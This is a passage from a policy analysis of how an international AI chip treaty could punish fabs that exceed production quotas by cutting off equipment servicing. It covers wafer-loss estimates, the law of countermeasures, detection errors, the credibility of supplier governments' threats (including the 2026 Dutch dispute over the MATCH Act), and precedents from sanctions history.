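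| Length of cut-off | Wafers lost, no salvage | Multiple of the overrun | Wafers lost, with salvage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 months | 12,000 | 1 | 4,000 |
| 12 months | 26,000 | 2 | 9,000 |
| 18 months | 88,000 | 7 | 36,000 |
| 24 months | 174,000 | 14 | 77,000 |

Doubling the cut-off from one year to two makes the total loss almost seven times as large. FDD Action (2026), an American advocacy group that supports the MATCH Act, expects that ending servicing and tightening DUV controls could make Huawei's existing fleet obsolete "within a few years". That would be far too severe a penalty for a 5 percent overrun, though it may suit a policy of holding an industry back.

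Cut-offs of the same length would also hurt some fabs far more than others. A one-year cut-off would reduce this fab's output by 88,000 wafers if it held no spares, but would have no effect if it held 20 spares. A treaty body should therefore set the penalty in wafers rather than months. The simplest way is to deduct the excess from the fab's next quota and cut off supplies only if the fab refuses to comply. The European Union does something similar with fishing quotas, deducting more than the excess catch when the overrun is large.

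If the fab does refuse, the order should state what will end the cut-off. One possible model is the draft superintelligence agreement by Scher and colleagues, which would require a state that takes Protective Actions to publish its conditions for stopping, and to stop once the other side meets them.

### Buyers of other chips

Most of the wafers lost to a cut-off could be for chips that break no rule. The fab in the earlier example uses six of its 20 scanners for AI chips and protects that production first. It would lose 174,000 wafers over two years, of which fewer than 3,000 would have carried AI chips.

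AI chip production is hard to separate from the production of other chips. McGuire notes that DUV scanners print most layers of every modern chip, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some of the processes for AI chips also make smartphone chips. A single site can also serve many markets. According to Verdict, Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, makes chips from 14 to 65 nanometres. The Dutch chipmaker NXP has two fabs in the same city, whose chips go into cars and medical devices. A carmaker cannot quickly replace a chip in a safety system, because it has to test the substitute first.

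Scher and colleagues' draft tells states to minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical" when they take Protective Actions. For a cut-off, this could mean letting the fab keep enough parts and materials for medical and car chips. But a laser module works the same way whichever chip the fab is printing, so inspectors would have to check that the fab used its allowance as promised.

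A more selective option is to withhold high-bandwidth memory, which current AI chips need in large amounts and most phone and car chips do not use. The fab could still make the processors, but the companies that assemble AI chips could not finish them. This would work only if the three main memory makers cooperated and the violator had no supply of its own. It would also leave a stock of processors without memory that someone could complete later.

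### Unfinished wafers and the restart

Wafers already inside the fab are also at risk. A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month and takes three months to finish each one holds about 60,000 unfinished wafers at any time, five times the overrun in the example. If scanners fail one by one, the fab can still finish most of these wafers. A sudden shortage of photoresist or cleaning chemicals is more dangerous, because some steps must follow one another within hours, before the wafer's surface oxidises or collects dirt.

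A winter storm in Texas in February 2021 showed how long a fab can take to recover from a sudden stop. NXP normally takes about a week to idle one of its Austin fabs safely and another two weeks to restart it. During the storm, NXP lost power, gas and water almost at once, with tens of thousands of unfinished wafers in its fabs. Utilities returned in late February. Staff then had to make the buildings safe, inspect the wafers, and test just under 1,000 tools in each fab, measuring the particles on every tool before certifying it for production. In mid-March NXP was still checking safety and had resumed only initial operations.

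Samsung's Austin fab got its power back on February 20, but KVUE's *Samsung's Austin semiconductor back in action after February freeze* reported that production came close to normal only in late March. The shutdown affected 71,000 wafers and cost Samsung 300 to 400 billion won ($270 million to $360 million), according to DCD.

Recovering from a cut-off would be easier than recovering from the storm in some ways and harder in others. The fab would keep its electricity and heating, so it could idle tools carefully, and no pipes would burst. But returning engineers would find months of wear, improvised repairs and perhaps copied parts, all of which they would have to check before they could vouch for a scanner's accuracy. NXP and Samsung also had their suppliers' help throughout.

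The fab keeps losing wafers after supplies resume. After a year without parts, about eight of the model fleet's 20 scanners are down. If engineers bring back two a month, the repairs take four months and the fab loses roughly another 16,000 wafers. That brings the total loss from a one-year cut-off to about 42,000 wafers, or three and a half times the overrun. A treaty body that wanted to take back a particular number of wafers would have to restore supplies well before the fab had lost that many.

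### Punishing one production line

Suppliers could try to spare lawful products by cutting off only the line that made the extra chips. American attempts to restrict single plants suggest that this is hard to police. In *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement*, McCaul (2024), then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that BIS could refuse an item to SMIC South but license it for another SMIC building connected to SMIC South by a wafer bridge. He wanted every SMIC plant in China inspected. If China refused a full audit, he wanted BIS to suspend all of SMIC's licences until it had access.

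SMIC South could have made its 7-nanometre chips with stockpiled parts and the Dutch and Japanese support it still received, so McCaul went too far in taking them as proof that someone was breaking the export rules. But inspectors' inability to see where parts go is a real problem, and governments tend to respond by widening the restriction from the plant to the company. The MATCH Act covers companies and their affiliates, partly to stop them from buying equipment for older plants and moving it to advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*.

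A fab can also switch some tools from older chips to advanced ones without moving them. The analyst Doug O'Laughlin told ChinaTalk that a metal deposition tool for older chips can often make advanced ones. Identifying the right plant can be difficult too. Hua Hong's Fab 6 in Shanghai, one of the two plants in the April 2026 letters, officially offers 28- and 22-nanometre technology, but The Standard reported that it was also developing a 7-nanometre process.

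Inspectors under a treaty would have better access than BIS has in China. Suppliers could tie each major part to the serial number of one scanner, and inspectors could log which tools an engineer repaired, but they could not control what the engineer taught colleagues from the next line. The fab could also move its AI chips to a line that still had service, so inspectors would have to monitor what every line made. With that much access, they could enforce a smaller quota directly, and cutting off only one line would add little.

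### What international law allows

If the treaty authorises cut-offs, its text sets their limits. Otherwise, a supplier state might have to rely on the law of countermeasures. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out this law in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a binding treaty, but international tribunals treat their main rules on countermeasures as customary law.

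A countermeasure is an act that would normally break an obligation to another state, but that the law excuses because that state broke an obligation first. If a supplier state has never promised to allow the exports, it can stop them without this excuse. Lawyers call such a lawful but unfriendly act retorsion. If a trade agreement protects the exports, the supplier state needs a legal justification to stop them. World Trade Organization rules are stricter still, requiring members to get authorisation before retaliating over a breach of those rules.

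Article 49 permits countermeasures only to induce the other state to comply, not to punish it. They must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. According to the commission's commentary, reproduced in ILSA's *Countermeasures*, irreparable damage could amount to punishment. Withholding laser modules for a year would probably pass this test more easily than leaving a fab to decay until nobody could restart it.

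Compliance includes making reparation as well as stopping the violation. If a fab overproduces, runs on its stock of spare parts for six months and then returns to its quota, the state could still have to make reparation for the extra chips, perhaps by surrendering them or accepting a lower quota the next year. Suppliers could keep withholding parts until it did. Otherwise, the fab would keep what it gained from overproducing and lose only the spares it had used.

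Article 51 requires countermeasures to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights involved. The United Nations commentary *Article 51. Proportionality* explains that this involves more than comparing financial losses. In a 1978 case, France had refused to let Pan Am switch to a different size of aircraft in London on certain flights, and the United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal accepted this harsher response because an important principle of aviation policy was at stake. But in 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube, after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project, was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

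A cut-off that costs twelve times the overrun would therefore not automatically be unlawful. At the yields assumed earlier, 12,000 wafers would give 144,000 working AI chips, and a state could argue that so many chips threatened its security. That argument would be much weaker if inspectors had tracked every chip to a monitored data centre. Harm to other countries that buy from the fab could also count against the cut-off.

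These rules apply between states, whereas the fab and its suppliers are usually companies. The wrongful act would be the fab's government failing to keep production within the limit it had accepted. A supplier's government would respond by suspending its obligations to that government, and would then use export law to stop ASML or Tokyo Electron from delivering to the fab. The fab could lose business or even go bankrupt and still have no claim under the law of countermeasures, which permits incidental harm to companies.

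Companies that hold rights of their own are an exception. Corn Products International brought a claim against Mexico over a tax that Mexico defended as a countermeasure against the United States. In 2008 the tribunal held that the North American Free Trade Agreement gave investors rights separate from their government's, so Mexico's dispute with that government could not excuse breaching them. A chipmaker might make the same argument if an investment treaty protected it against the supplier's government.

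It is also unclear which governments could act. The commission's rules cover countermeasures by injured states, and its commentary describes countermeasures by other states as controversial. The Netherlands might control the crucial parts but be unable to show that a fab's overproduction had injured it in particular. The treaty should therefore state that overproduction injures every member, or name the suppliers' governments and authorise them to act.

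Article 50 also bars countermeasures that affect fundamental human rights, and it requires a state to keep following any dispute procedure that applies between it and the other side. Withholding parts from a chip fab is much less severe than starving a population, but it could raise human rights concerns if it caused a shortage of chips for medical equipment, which is another reason to exempt those chips.

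### Unlikely detection and mistaken findings

Suppose that a fab values a lost wafer as much as an extra one, and that suppliers always act on a finding. A penalty equal to the overrun then deters the fab only if it is certain to be caught. If inspectors catch one violation in ten, the penalty must exceed ten times the overrun. The one-year cut-off, which loses the fab about twice the overrun before the restart, deters it only if the chance of detection is above 47 percent. For the two-year cut-off, the threshold is about 7 percent. This is the best argument for a severe penalty, but it is hard to reconcile with the law of countermeasures, which does not allow extra punishment to make up for violations nobody found. States would have to agree in the treaty on how much to multiply the penalty.

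Severe penalties become dangerous when inspectors might have miscounted. Suppose their count of a fab's AI chip wafers has a standard error of 3 percent, meaning that about two counts in three fall within 3 percent of the truth. About one count in 21 would then wrongly show a fab exactly at its limit exceeding it by 5 percent or more. Inspectors who count wafers at ten fabs once a year for five years make 50 counts. If one of those involves a real overrun of 5 percent and the other 49 are of fabs exactly at their limits, inspectors should expect about 2.3 false findings and have an even chance of catching the real overrun. Fewer than one finding in five would be correct. With a standard error of 1.5 percent, about 96 percent of findings would be correct.

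The supplier's government bears some of this risk. According to the commission's commentary, a state that takes countermeasures acts "at its peril" and may be responsible for a wrongful act of its own if it is wrong about the breach.

A parts cut-off takes effect slowly, which leaves time to correct a mistaken finding. The model fab loses no output for six months, so if inspectors find their mistake in that time, suppliers can replace the spares it used and little harm is done. A treaty body could therefore stop parts deliveries on a provisional finding and withhold materials only after a second count. The drawback is that a guilty fab could also keep up full output for those six months.

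The two arguments mostly concern different violations. Miscounts are a problem at declared fabs, where inspectors measure production every year and would probably notice a large overrun. Detection is least likely when a fab hides a production line or falsifies its records. No one needs a precise wafer count to know that a hidden line is illegal. A treaty could therefore deduct small declared overruns from the next quota, with a margin for error, and keep long cut-offs for deliberate concealment.

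## Whether suppliers and their governments would carry out the threat

Stopping a fab's supplies costs the supplier sales and may provoke retaliation, and the extra chips will already have been made. Governments that meant the threat when they made it may therefore prefer to drop it once a fab has ignored it.

### Four choices in sequence

The problem is easiest to see as a series of decisions:

1. The fab, or the government behind it, decides whether to overproduce.
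2. If inspectors find a violation, the treaty's members decide whether to order a cut-off.
3. Each supplier's government decides whether to stop the supplies.
4. The violator's government decides whether to comply or retaliate. If it retaliates, the suppliers' governments decide whether to hold firm.

Game theorists analyse a sequence of violation, cutoff and retaliation by starting from the last step. If the violator expects suppliers' governments to give way under retaliation, it will retaliate. A government that foresees this has little reason to cut off supplies, and a fab that expects no cutoff can safely exceed the limits.

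At the third step, a supplier's government gains from enforcing the treaty only if

B > S + r × R

B is the value to that government of punishing the violation rather than ignoring it, S is what its companies lose from the cut-off itself, r is the probability of retaliation, and R is the loss from retaliation if it happens. Since the extra chips already exist, B comes mostly from stopping further overproduction at the fab and deterring other fabs. If the overrun is small or the treaty is collapsing anyway, B may be close to zero, and the government would then be worse off carrying out the threat than doing nothing.

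The threat is carried out only if every step succeeds, so the probabilities of the steps multiply. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the treaty's members order a cut-off, a 70 percent chance that the supplier's government obeys, and a 60 percent chance that it holds firm under retaliation. The violator would then put the chance that the threat is carried out, called q earlier, at about 34 percent. In the earlier example of a fab that gains $1 billion by cheating, the loss needed to deter it rises from $4 billion to about $6 billion. If three suppliers' governments must obey and each decides independently, the loss needed rises to about $12 billion.

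### What ASML could lose

ASML made a net profit of €5 billion on record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Servicing and upgrading installed machines brought in €3.29 billion, or 28 percent, of those sales (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales for the year.

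Estimates of how much of this is at risk vary widely. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the usually cited figure for Chinese service revenue at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, but says ASML could lose up to $9 billion in total Chinese sales. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could reduce revenue by 14 to 15 percent and operating income by 16 to 17 percent. The revenue loss looks too high for servicing alone, because it would equal about half of ASML's service business worldwide. It matches Bank of America's estimate for losing immersion sales and servicing together, so it probably covers both.

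If a treaty penalty cut off servicing to a fab with 20 of China's 343 immersion scanners, and each scanner brings in an equal share of the service revenue, ASML would lose $60 million to $90 million a year. Retaliation that closed the whole Chinese market could cost it $9 billion in sales. Even a 10 percent chance of that is an expected loss of $900 million, so a government deciding whether to enforce the treaty would worry much more about retaliation than about the lost service revenue. The sales figures overstate the damage, since ASML would save the cost of making the machines and could sell some of them elsewhere.

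### The Dutch dispute of 2026

The MATCH Act, a US bill that would press allies to restrict servicing in China, has shown how one supplier's government reacts to such a demand. *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (NL Times, June 2026) reported that Dutch ministers were in Washington for the second time in a short period to discuss the bill, and that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, seemed mainly irritated after the talks.

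The Dutch foreign ministry rejected the bill in November. Stanciuc reported that the ministry mainly objected to American law reaching beyond American borders, because it believes each country should set its own export rules. According to IO+, the Dutch government would rather decide on licences case by case and thinks controls work best when countries cooperate voluntarily.

On November 26, Sjoerdsma told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". The minister also called the issue a matter of national interest, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026). The cabinet was already preparing for the bill to pass. If it did, Faisal reported, the cabinet would formally ask Washington not to enforce it.

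The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" the next day and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. He described ASML's technology as one of the few for which both the Americans and the Chinese depend on Europe, and said the Dutch must guard that position with all their might (Nieuws.nl, *Jetten wil ASML bespreken met Trump op G20 in Miami*, 2026). The News International's *Dutch PM to discuss MATCH ACT chip export controls with Trump* (2026) reported that Europe was considering retaliation against the United States if the bill became law.

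Parliament took the same side. After members passed a motion with broad support, its foreign trade committee wrote directly to the US Congress, warning that the legislation would replace partnership with coercion. Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026) describes writing directly to Congress as an unusual step. On December 4 Jetten announced that the cabinet would send a letter too, and said existing rules and agreements made the bill unnecessary, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026). Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026) predicted a vote in mid-December, with almost no chance of defeating the bill while it was tied to the US defence budget.

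ASML opposes the bill as counterproductive and is counting on Chinese customers. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said on the company's October earnings call that the building of new Chinese fabs should support demand in 2027 and beyond, according to Zhang.

The bill's American sponsors reply with arguments about fairness and security. Senator Pete Ricketts complains in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* that US controls are stricter than those of close allies, which "puts American companies last". The complaint has some force, since American toolmakers had to withdraw from advanced Chinese fabs in 2022 while ASML and Tokyo Electron stayed. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told a Dutch newspaper that the US and the Netherlands share a security interest, and that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build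 an industry that would eventually push ASML out of the market.

If Moolenaar is right, ASML's future sales in China are worth less than they seem, and the Netherlands has less to lose by enforcing a treaty. But Jetten's remarks suggest that the Dutch see China's dependence on ASML as an asset to preserve. Using it as a penalty would weaken that dependence, because every cut-off encourages China to find substitutes.

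The dispute is only indirect evidence of how the Dutch would act under a treaty. The Dutch government has restricted exports of scanners to China for years, and parliament's motion asked Congress not to pass the bill "in this form". Much of the Dutch anger is about who decides on the restrictions. A Dutch government might well enforce a penalty it had agreed to in advance, though the commercial reasons for refusing would still apply.

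The United States might not carry out the threat either. Some observers told Faisal that Washington might grant servicing licences even under the MATCH Act, because a large fall in Chinese chip output could raise prices worldwide. The United States has also let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds, according to IO+. A violator could reasonably conclude that it can avoid the penalty by bargaining with Washington.

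### Japan's position

These reports on the MATCH Act mention no Japanese minister, so Japan's position is easier to judge from what it has done. Japan joined the United States in restricting new tools in 2023, but ChinaTalk points out that it still lets Tokyo Electron service equipment in advanced Chinese fabs.

Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had repeatedly warned Japan of severe economic retaliation if it further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Toyota had privately told the Japanese government that it feared losing access to minerals it needed to make cars. The warnings may have helped keep Japanese engineers in Chinese fabs without China having to retaliate, although Japan has never said so.

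### How a violator could retaliate

China mines about 70 percent of the world's rare earths and refines about 90 percent. These metals are used in many electronic parts and in strong magnets, which scanners need for the motors that move the wafer stage. In 2010, Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped for about two months during a dispute over Japan's arrest of a fishing boat captain.

China used the same leverage more widely in 2025. In April, after the United States raised tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, and within weeks Ford and Suzuki had briefly halted some car production. In October it announced much broader controls, which would have covered foreign goods containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. After Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of that month, China suspended the October measures for a year. In return, the United States suspended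 a rule that extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. The United States has therefore already put an export control on hold in response to retaliation.

The Netherlands had a similar experience that autumn. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government gave itself the power to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. China responded within days by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese packaging plant, which finished most of the company's chips, and carmakers soon warned of shortages. China began to allow some exports again in early November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on November 19. Most of the damage fell on carmakers in other countries, so a Dutch minister considering cutting off a fab would have to expect objections from the German and Japanese governments as well as from China.

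China can also punish the supplier directly. Under decrees it adopted in 2026, foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions face heavy penalties, according to IO+. ASML would then have to break Chinese law to obey a treaty order. China would have to repeal or amend these decrees before a treaty penalty could work against its own fabs.

Retaliation also hurts the country that uses it, because its customers look for other suppliers. After 2010 Japan financed an Australian rare earth producer and reduced its dependence on Chinese rare earths from about 90 percent to about 60 percent. A violator's government might therefore save retaliation for a dispute more important than one fab's excess output.

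A supplier has more to lose if the violator is one of its largest customers, as TSMC is for ASML. If a customer accounted for a quarter of ASML's sales, losing it would cost ASML about €11.7 billion a year in revenue at the third-quarter rate, even if nobody retaliated. Stopping TSMC would also halt production of most of the world's advanced chips, so the governments that ordered the penalty would harm their own industries. But Taiwan could hardly retaliate against countries it relies on for its security, and TSMC's EUV scanners would probably falter within months. Suppliers might therefore need to stop only briefly, but the threat is still hard to believe because carrying it out would cause a worldwide chip shortage.

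### The Soviet pipeline dispute of 1982

Allies have refused to enforce American sanctions before. In December 1981 Poland's communist government declared martial law, and the Reagan administration responded by banning American exports for a Soviet pipeline that would carry gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 it extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies using American technology under licence.

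European governments were outraged. France ordered the local subsidiary of an American company, Dresser, to deliver compressors for the pipeline, and Britain forbade several companies to obey the American ban. In September 1982 a court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American owner, to deliver equipment bound for the Soviet Union, ruling that the United States had no jurisdiction over the sale. The United States punished some of the companies but lifted the sanctions that November, and the pipeline opened in 1984.

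ChinaTalk gives several reasons why the MATCH Act might fare better than Reagan's 1982 pipeline order. Reagan's order surprised the allies, but Washington has been negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan about chip tools for years. Both countries already accept some American action against the smuggling of banned tools abroad. European leaders in 1982 also thought the pipeline was vital to their energy security, while ChinaTalk argues that a servicing ban threatens only particular companies' income. Sjoerdsma's appeal to the national interest suggests that the Dutch think more than ASML's income is at stake.

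The United States also has more leverage over ASML than it had over most of the pipeline companies, because ASML makes scanner lasers in California. This makes it harder for the Dutch to refuse an American demand, but a treaty that relied on such pressure would repeat the mistake of 1982. That year, the United States imposed a penalty on European companies without much consultation, and European governments refused to enforce it, having never accepted it. A treaty could avoid both problems if supplier governments were consulted on the penalty and accepted it in advance.

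### What research on sanctions has found

Most studies of sanctions count cases in which governments imposed them. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, judged sanctions at least partly successful in 34 percent of 204 episodes. Robert Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, accepted only five of the 40 successes that an earlier edition of Hufbauer and Schott's book had found among 115 cases, because in most of the others the target had yielded to force or had not really conceded.

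These figures may understate how well threats work, because a threat that succeeds is never followed by sanctions. Suppose governments threaten 100 targets with sanctions and 50 give in. The governments then sanction the other 50, and 12 of those give in. A study of imposed sanctions would report a success rate of 24 percent, although 62 of the 100 targets had given in.

Daniel Drezner's *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) found this kind of bias in American cases, where targets made larger concessions when the dispute ended at the threat stage. Thomas Bayard and Kimberly Elliott's *Reciprocity and Retaliation in U.S. Trade Policy* (1994) examined 72 disputes in which the United States could threaten trade penalties. The United States rarely imposed them, and it achieved its aims at least partly in about half of the disputes. That is better than 34 percent, but the demands usually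 concerned market access, which is easier to concede than a matter of national security.

The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset, the largest to include threats, covers 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005. *Multilateral versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* (Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan, 2009) used an earlier version and found that sanctions worked more often when several countries acted together. This favours a treaty over American pressure alone.

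Drezner also argues in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) that rivals concede less than friends do, because a country that expects more disputes fears that giving in now will weaken it in the next one. China would probably see a threat to its chip fabs this way, but it might find it easier to comply if the same penalty applied to American fabs.

This research supports threatening a cut-off more strongly than imposing one. Chip controls on China are weak evidence either way, because they were mostly unconditional and never tested whether a fab would obey a limit to keep its suppliers.

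### Ways to make the threat binding

One remedy is to make the cutoff happen by default. Governments could issue suppliers three-month export licences for each fab, and renew them only if inspectors certified that the fab was within its limit. A minister who wanted to spare a violator would then have to issue new licences openly, instead of quietly failing to sign a cutoff order.

Governments may still be tempted to renew licences when they expire. ASML kept servicing Chinese scanners after its licences were reportedly due to lapse at the end of 2024. Short licences also worry fabs that comply with the limits. If each renewal carries a 1 percent chance of being blocked by a mistake or political quarrel, a fab that needs four renewals a year faces a 3.9 percent chance of an undeserved cut-off each year. That is above the 3.3 percent at which the fab in the earlier example starts to prepare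 for a cut-off, and preparation weakens the penalty.

An automatic trigger would go further by requiring a cut-off whenever inspectors report a violation. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar provision. If a participating state complained to the UN Security Council, earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore sanctions but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany triggered the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later.

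But Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions. A trigger can create a legal obligation without anyone's consent, but customs officers may still let shipments through. For a chip treaty, each supplier state would have to write the trigger into its own export law, making deliveries to the fab illegal as soon as inspectors reported a violation.

National law can also reduce the pressure to back down. ChinaTalk argues that when Congress fixes a policy in law, the president can tell foreign negotiators there is nothing to bargain over, which gives them less reason to retaliate. One of its examples is the Jackson-Vanik amendment of 1974, which denied normal trade terms to communist countries. The Soviet Union repudiated a trade agreement with the United States in January 1975 over the amendment's conditions, so ChinaTalk understates the blowback when it says it was minimal because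 the measure came from Congress.

The amendment is still a useful model because it was conditional. Congress tied better trade terms to freedom of emigration and let the president waive the restriction, subject to yearly review. A treaty penalty could use the same structure, with supplies resuming once inspectors certify compliance. But ChinaTalk expects the Trump administration to find some room for deals in how strictly it enforces the MATCH Act, and a law implementing the treaty would have the same weakness.

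Compensation can remove part of a supplier's reason to resist. Treaty members could replace ASML's lost service revenue from the 20-scanner fab for under $100 million a year. Insuring ASML against the loss of its Chinese sales would cost much more. At a 5 percent yearly risk of losing $9 billion in sales, a fair premium would be $450 million a year. Neither payment would help other companies, such as a German carmaker that could not get magnets.

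The members could discourage retaliation by promising to respond together if a violator's government punishes any one supplier state. The European Union has had a law for this purpose since 2023, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which lets it answer economic pressure on one EU country with trade restrictions. If such a promise lowered the probability of retaliation from 10 to 2 percent, ASML's expected loss of sales would fall from $900 million to $180 million. That $720 million reduction is several times more than compensation for lost servicing would save. But each member would be tempted to leave the costly response to the others.

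Compensation and joint stockpiles of rare earths would help most if members set them up before a violation, when nobody knows whose fab will break the rules first. A potential violator could then see that the suppliers' governments were ready to bear the losses.

### Whether a treaty would change the incentives

If the Netherlands and Japan signed a treaty, they would be enforcing their own commitment with their own laws, which would answer the main Dutch objection to the MATCH Act. A violator that had accepted the penalty in advance could not easily call it foreign interference, and retaliating would be a second breach.

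The benefit of enforcing could also be larger. The MATCH Act's sponsors want to preserve an American lead in AI, which is worth much less to the Netherlands than to the United States, whereas the treaty would aim to prevent dangers that its members believe they share. If the Dutch government thought that unlimited AI chip production threatened Dutch lives, losing $9 billion of ASML's sales would seem a small loss by comparison. But if it had signed mainly to please its allies, it might back down after the first serious retaliation.

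Nuclear trade shows that countries with a shared goal may not all enforce it. After India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976. The United States supplied fuel for India's Tarapur power station. A 1978 law required it to stop unless India opened all its nuclear facilities to inspection, but President Carter approved another shipment in 1980, partly to protect relations with India. In 1982 France took over the supply with American agreement. India had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had not agreed to a cutoff as a penalty, but the United States hesitated because enforcing its rule would have hurt a valuable relationship, and governments of chip tool suppliers could face the same conflict.

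The draft superintelligence agreement makes this conflict worse for supplier states, because its Executive Council would at first leave out the Netherlands and Japan. Both would bear much of the cost of decisions made by the United States and China, and the Dutch parliament is already protesting against a similar situation. Seats on the Council would give both countries a reason to defend its findings and would let them settle the terms of compensation before they had to stop any deliveries.
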